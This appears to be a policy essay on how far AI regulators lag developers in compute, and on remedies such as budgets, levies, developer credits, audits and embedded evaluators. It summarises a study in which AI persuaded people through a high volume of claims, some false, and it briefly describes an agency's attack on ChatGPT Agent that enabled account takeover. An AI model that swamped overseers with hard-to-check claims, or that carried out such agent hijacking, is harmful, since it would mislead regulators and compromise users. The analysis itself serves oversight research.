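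In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still moved people only 8.3 points more than chats on unrelated topics did, and 4.6 points less than the AI did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

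In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by seven pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

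This should worry an agency whose staff have to read a developer's submissions, but it is indirect evidence about regulation. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, not officials or judges. The AI's advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, and officials probably know even more. Each participant also heard only one side. In a dispute, the agency can answer the developer, and hearing both sides of a debate has helped human judges correct false beliefs.

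The study also compared AI with people, whereas in future disputes both sides will use AI. It didn't test whether a persuader with 1,000 times the compute beats one with less. The logarithmic pattern suggests that each further increase in volume would add less, and readers only have time to read so much.

Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This is only partly reassuring, because a model's approval may stay in force long after the arguments for it have lost their effect on the official who granted it.

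### Page limits, burdens of proof and the power to decide

An agency can write the rules of a dispute so that a developer gains less from producing more text. When the European Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings before a possible fine, the developer's reply must be succinct, clear and within a length limit. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. An earlier draft of the rules allowed 50 pages and a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Even if a developer used 10,000 agents to write its reply, an official could read 50 pages of 500 words each in under two hours.

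The developer can still use its compute to choose what goes into those pages. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 better. Writing a thousand times as many drafts therefore less than triples the improvement. The persuasion study is consistent with this, since the AI lost its advantage when it had to write short messages slowly.

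A page limit on some documents also leaves the others unlimited. A developer can answer an earlier request for information with a huge number of files, which the agency's agents would have to sort through, and the threat of a fine for incomplete answers gives it a good excuse to do so. Strict limits can also harm an honest developer that needs 80 pages to explain why a test result is misleading.

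The Commission's rules also restrict who can search its evidence. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file, and they can't pass it on, so the developer can't run its own agents on it. The outside experts presumably could, if the terms of disclosure allow it.

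The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. Singh and colleagues observe that it normally falls on the regulator, which knows less about the model than the developer and often has to rely on a limited sample of the model's behaviour. The developer then only needs to create enough doubt, and every extra objection may help. If the developer has to prove that its model is safe, as with a safety case, doubt counts against the developer.

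How much moving the burden to the developer helps the agency depends on how strongly effort counts. At a ratio of 1,000 and m at 0.2, the agency's odds of winning are about one to four. If the move quadrupled those odds, the agency would win half its cases. With m at 1, the same change would raise its chance of winning only from 0.1 to 0.4 percent. Moving the burden also can't stop a developer with far more capacity from producing evidence that looks convincing but is wrong.

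Some agencies can act before a dispute is resolved. The Commission can use its emergency power to keep a model off the market with only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. This gives the developer a reason to resolve the dispute quickly, whereas it would otherwise gain from a long dispute by continuing to sell the model. The Commission also decides on the fine itself, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but by then the Commission has already made it and has had time to prepare its defence.

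The British institute and its American counterpart can only advise, so a developer that casts enough doubt on their findings may face no consequences. The compute ratio therefore probably matters more in their disputes with developers than in the Commission's, even when the developer and the evidence are the same.

An agency with the power to decide can still be wrong, and a developer may win an argument because its analysis is better. An agency that stops considering long or sophisticated replies will sometimes ban a safe model or demand a useless safeguard. It can best protect against such mistakes by checking the few claims on which its decision depends, which takes far less capacity than answering everything the developer sends.

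## Ways to narrow the gap or make it matter less

An agency that checks only the most important claims still needs compute, staff and access to the models. Governments can pay for these, accept them from developers or require developers to provide them. Most proposals would raise an agency's absolute capacity, but few would stop the compute ratio from rising again as developers grow.

### Larger budgets

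H.R. 9363, a bill to put the American testing centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice its present funding. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman also wanted more than $20 million, and its leading Democrat said she would have supported the amendment, as FedScoop reports.

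An authorisation permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately. By November the centre's funding had not risen, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress had not settled its spending totals for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

The effect on the compute ratio would depend on how the centre divided the money. The table uses the middle estimate of a developer's analytic compute, $300 million a year at customers' prices. In the last column, the centre keeps its other costs at $9 million and spends the rest on tokens.

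| Annual budget | Ratio with a tenth spent on tokens | Ratio with everything above $9 million spent on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 300 | 300 |
| $20 million | 150 | 27 |
| $100 million | 30 | 3.3 |

The last column looks much better, but the centre's current staff could not check that much analysis, so a sensible division would lie somewhere in between.

Growth in developers' compute would also undo the improvement. If their analytic compute grows three- to fourfold a year, as their total compute spending does, the ratio would return to its starting point six to eight months after a doubling of the centre's token budget. After a tenfold increase, this would take 20 to 25 months, but the bill fixes the budget for six years.

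Britain has been more generous. HM Treasury says the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute is for testing, research and technical standards, but gives no separate figure for compute. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year. All of the institute's extra money is about 1.3 percent of that.

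A publicly funded agency doesn't need developers' money, but it does depend on politicians. According to the Associated Press, the White House recently had the American centre's officials start reporting to it informally. Critics fear that this could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

### Public computers

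A government can also give its agency time on a computer it already owns. Suppose the agency may use 500 of the 5,000 H100 chips in a national research computer. Renting 500 chips would cost about $8.5 million a year, nearly the American centre's whole budget. If the agency ran an open-weight model of similar size to Claude as efficiently as Anthropic runs Claude, the chips could produce tokens that would cost up to $57 million at Anthropic's prices. No developer could read the agency's queries, limit their number or cut off its access.

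But the agency would have to use weaker models. Running a model requires its weights, the numbers that training produces, and developers keep the weights of their best models secret. A public computer can run open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by about four months, but it can run a closed model only if the developer agrees to install it there. The developer would probably demand strong protection against theft first.

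A 2026 US executive order, EO 14409, deals with access instead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced cyber capabilities, and the government may ask participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets them. This would shorten the government's wait for new models, but 30 days of access is of limited use to an agency that can't run many tests.

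American plans for public computing mostly serve scientists. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing, data and tools. A bill to make it permanent passed the House science committee 29–0 on the same day as H.R. 9363. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to problems such as quantum science and nuclear energy, is itself short of computing power. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that its head, Darío Gil, has complained of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. An agency would have to compete with these users for computing time.

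Britain's new £600 million package doesn't seem to help either. CNA's list of its contents, which accounts for roughly the full amount, includes a chip design academy but no computer for the AI Security Institute.

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure at the Pentagon. If Congress agreed and the Pentagon lent a thousandth of that capacity to the testing centre, that would be worth $46 million, more than four times the centre's annual budget.

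### Credits from developers

Free API credits from developers can expand an overseer's capacity within days, because developers already have the chips and the best models. METR refuses payment from developers, but its policy is to accept free credits. It could probably manage without them. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, and the credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation were worth about 0.6 percent of that. But OpenAI had to grant the high rate limits and the version of the model without cyber filters, which money alone would not have bought.

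Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will receive much larger gifts. OpenAI has promised it £100 million in compute and credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Together these are worth up to about $267 million, more than 26 times the American centre's annual budget. The lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It won't regulate either company, so it can depend on them with less risk than an agency could.

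Such gifts cost developers much less than their face value. If Anthropic spends 15 pence to serve each pound's worth of tokens, as its average costs suggest, £100 million of credits would cost it about £15 million, plus any sales it lost because it was short of chips. A developer can therefore quite cheaply make an agency heavily dependent on it.

A developer that supplies credits can also see how an agency spends them, because the agency's queries run on the developer's servers. Unless the two sides agree on some protection, the developer could learn which incidents the agency is investigating and what it suspects. The European Commission's right to have logging switched off may not cover the models it uses as analysts. Buying analyst models from a rival company would hide the queries from the developer under investigation, but the rival could read them.

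A developer can also attach conditions to access or withdraw it. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says it disclosed any other redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also says its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. An agency that loses such a relationship still has to oversee the same developer, while an outside evaluator can study something else.

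### Levies

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, called for a token tax at the panel where Kevin Frazier warned of a tokenocracy, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even a small tax could raise a lot of money. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. A levy of 0.1 percent of that revenue would raise $65 million a year from that company alone, more than six times the American centre's budget.

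A levy also grows with the industry. Let S be what a developer spends on analysis in a year, at customers' prices, and V its revenue. If the levy rate is r and the agency spends a fraction f of the proceeds on tokens, then

compute ratio = (S / V) / (f × r)

With S at $300 million, V at $65 billion, r at 0.1 percent and f at one half, the ratio is about nine. It stays the same as the developer grows, provided the developer keeps spending the same share of its revenue on analysis. If the overseer's budget were fixed instead, the ratio would rise as the developer grew.

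At a price of $10 per million tokens, a 0.1 percent levy on revenue equals a tax of one cent per million tokens. If the price fell by half, a tax fixed at one cent would take twice the share of revenue. A tax on tokens sold would also miss the tokens used by a developer's own agents, including those that do its research. Taxing every token would cover them but would also make safety monitoring more expensive, so lawmakers might want to exempt monitoring.

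An agency funded by a levy on the industry's sales would come to depend on those sales. If it kept a model with $20 billion in annual sales off the market, a 0.1 percent levy would bring in $20 million less a year, so the agency would have a financial reason to approve the model. The government could weaken this incentive by collecting the levy itself and setting the agency's budget separately.

A compulsory levy still gives an overseer more independence than direct payment by the developer it examines. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. A developer could stop hiring an auditor it disliked, but it would have to keep paying a levy even if the agency criticised it.

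### Tests on the developer's own hardware

The law could also require a developer to run the agency's tests at its own expense. The 355 long cyberattack attempts priced earlier at $426,000 would cost Anthropic about $64,000 to run, at its average serving costs. The agency could then ask for results at several token budgets and see whether the score was still rising. The compute ratio would hardly matter, because the agency's own compute would no longer limit the test.

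OpenAI recognises in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that the compute a model gets during a test changes what an evaluation finds. The European Commission's power to demand a minimum throughput already partly addresses this.

A developer that runs an evaluator's tests may be able to read them and train its model to pass. A pilot by Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried to prevent this. Three Google DeepMind researchers write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments. If the method works at a larger scale, an agency could run tests on a developer's chips without revealing the questions.

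An overseer that relied on the developer to run its tests would still have to rerun a random sample to check that the developer had tested the right model and reported the results honestly. It would also need staff to design the tests and interpret the results.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. AVERI, which supported the law, argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. A compliance audit mainly compares a company's conduct with its obligations, so it may need documents and interviews more than compute. If an auditor wants to run large tests, its contract should specify the compute it will get.

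In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges that sounded more ambitious, promising to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings.

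Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest and needs approval to publish. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, while the non-profits Anthropic is talking to would use their own money. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

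In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promises Apollo and Transluce "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will set its own priorities in studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

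Of these arrangements, the promise to Apollo and Transluce comes closest to guaranteeing compute, but it doesn't specify an amount or who decides how much is needed. Reuters' account of Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't mention a compute allowance. If "employee-level" covered compute, the allowance could be large. In a working year, six evaluators would use $900,000 worth of inference at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher, and $10.5 million worth at the rate of its heaviest users.

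Critics have focused on other limits. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, whom OpenAI must approve in advance. The company replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include technical infeasibility and protecting intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

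Embedded evaluators don't work for an agency, so they raise its capacity only through what they publish or share with it. Apollo, for example, will publish two reports, but it can use what OpenAI employees say only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Agency's absolute capacity | Compute ratio | New dependence |
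|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | Rises | Falls, then climbs as developers grow | Politicians |
| Public computers | Rises, but with weaker models | Falls, then climbs as developers grow | The computer's owner |
| Developer credits | Rises quickly | Falls while the credits last | The developer |
| Levy on revenue | Rises with the industry | Falls, then stays roughly level | The industry's sales |
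| Tests on the developer's hardware | Rises for testing only | Hardly matters for those tests | The developer's honesty |
| Audits the developer commissions | Rises if the agency can use the findings | Doesn't change | An auditor the developer pays |
| Embedded evaluators | Rises if they share their findings | Doesn't change | The developer's terms |

A levy and a duty to run tests would probably work best together. The developer would provide most of the compute for testing, and the agency could use its own money for work it has to keep private, such as investigating a suspected breach. Public computers could handle the part of that work that open-weight models can do well enough.

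### Money without staff or powers

More money may achieve little if an agency can't hire people or make anyone act on its findings. Transformer argues that the American centre lacks authority and influence as well as funds. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, his replacement left after a few months, and no one has held the post permanently since. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts the centre needs can easily earn more in the private sector. H.R. 9363 would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap.

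Small teams have the same problem inside a developer. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes the security consultant Jacob Krell on METR's team at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects such a team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. Even if each of the six had as much compute as an Anthropic employee, a developer with 200 people on the same kind of work would have about 33 times the team's total compute.

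However, money can pay for people as well as tokens. If the American centre received $100 million and spent half of it on staff at $250,000 each, it could employ 200 people, or 40 for each of five developers. Kratsios suggests recruiting talented people for temporary "tours of duty", which he says also takes resources. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres already have technical staff and secure facilities, and don't rely on developers' money.

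The British institute also lacks regulatory powers, but it has far more money than the American centre and more than three times the staff. Transformer points out that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that the centre found. Money may explain the difference, but so may the institute's closer ties to the rest of its government.

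The American centre has also had successes. In 2025 it found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a collaboration that made its products safer. OpenAI had good reason to welcome the finding, because customers don't want a product that attackers can take over. A developer has much less reason to welcome a finding that would delay a profitable model, and an agency without legal powers can't force the developer to act, however much compute the agency used to produce the evidence.
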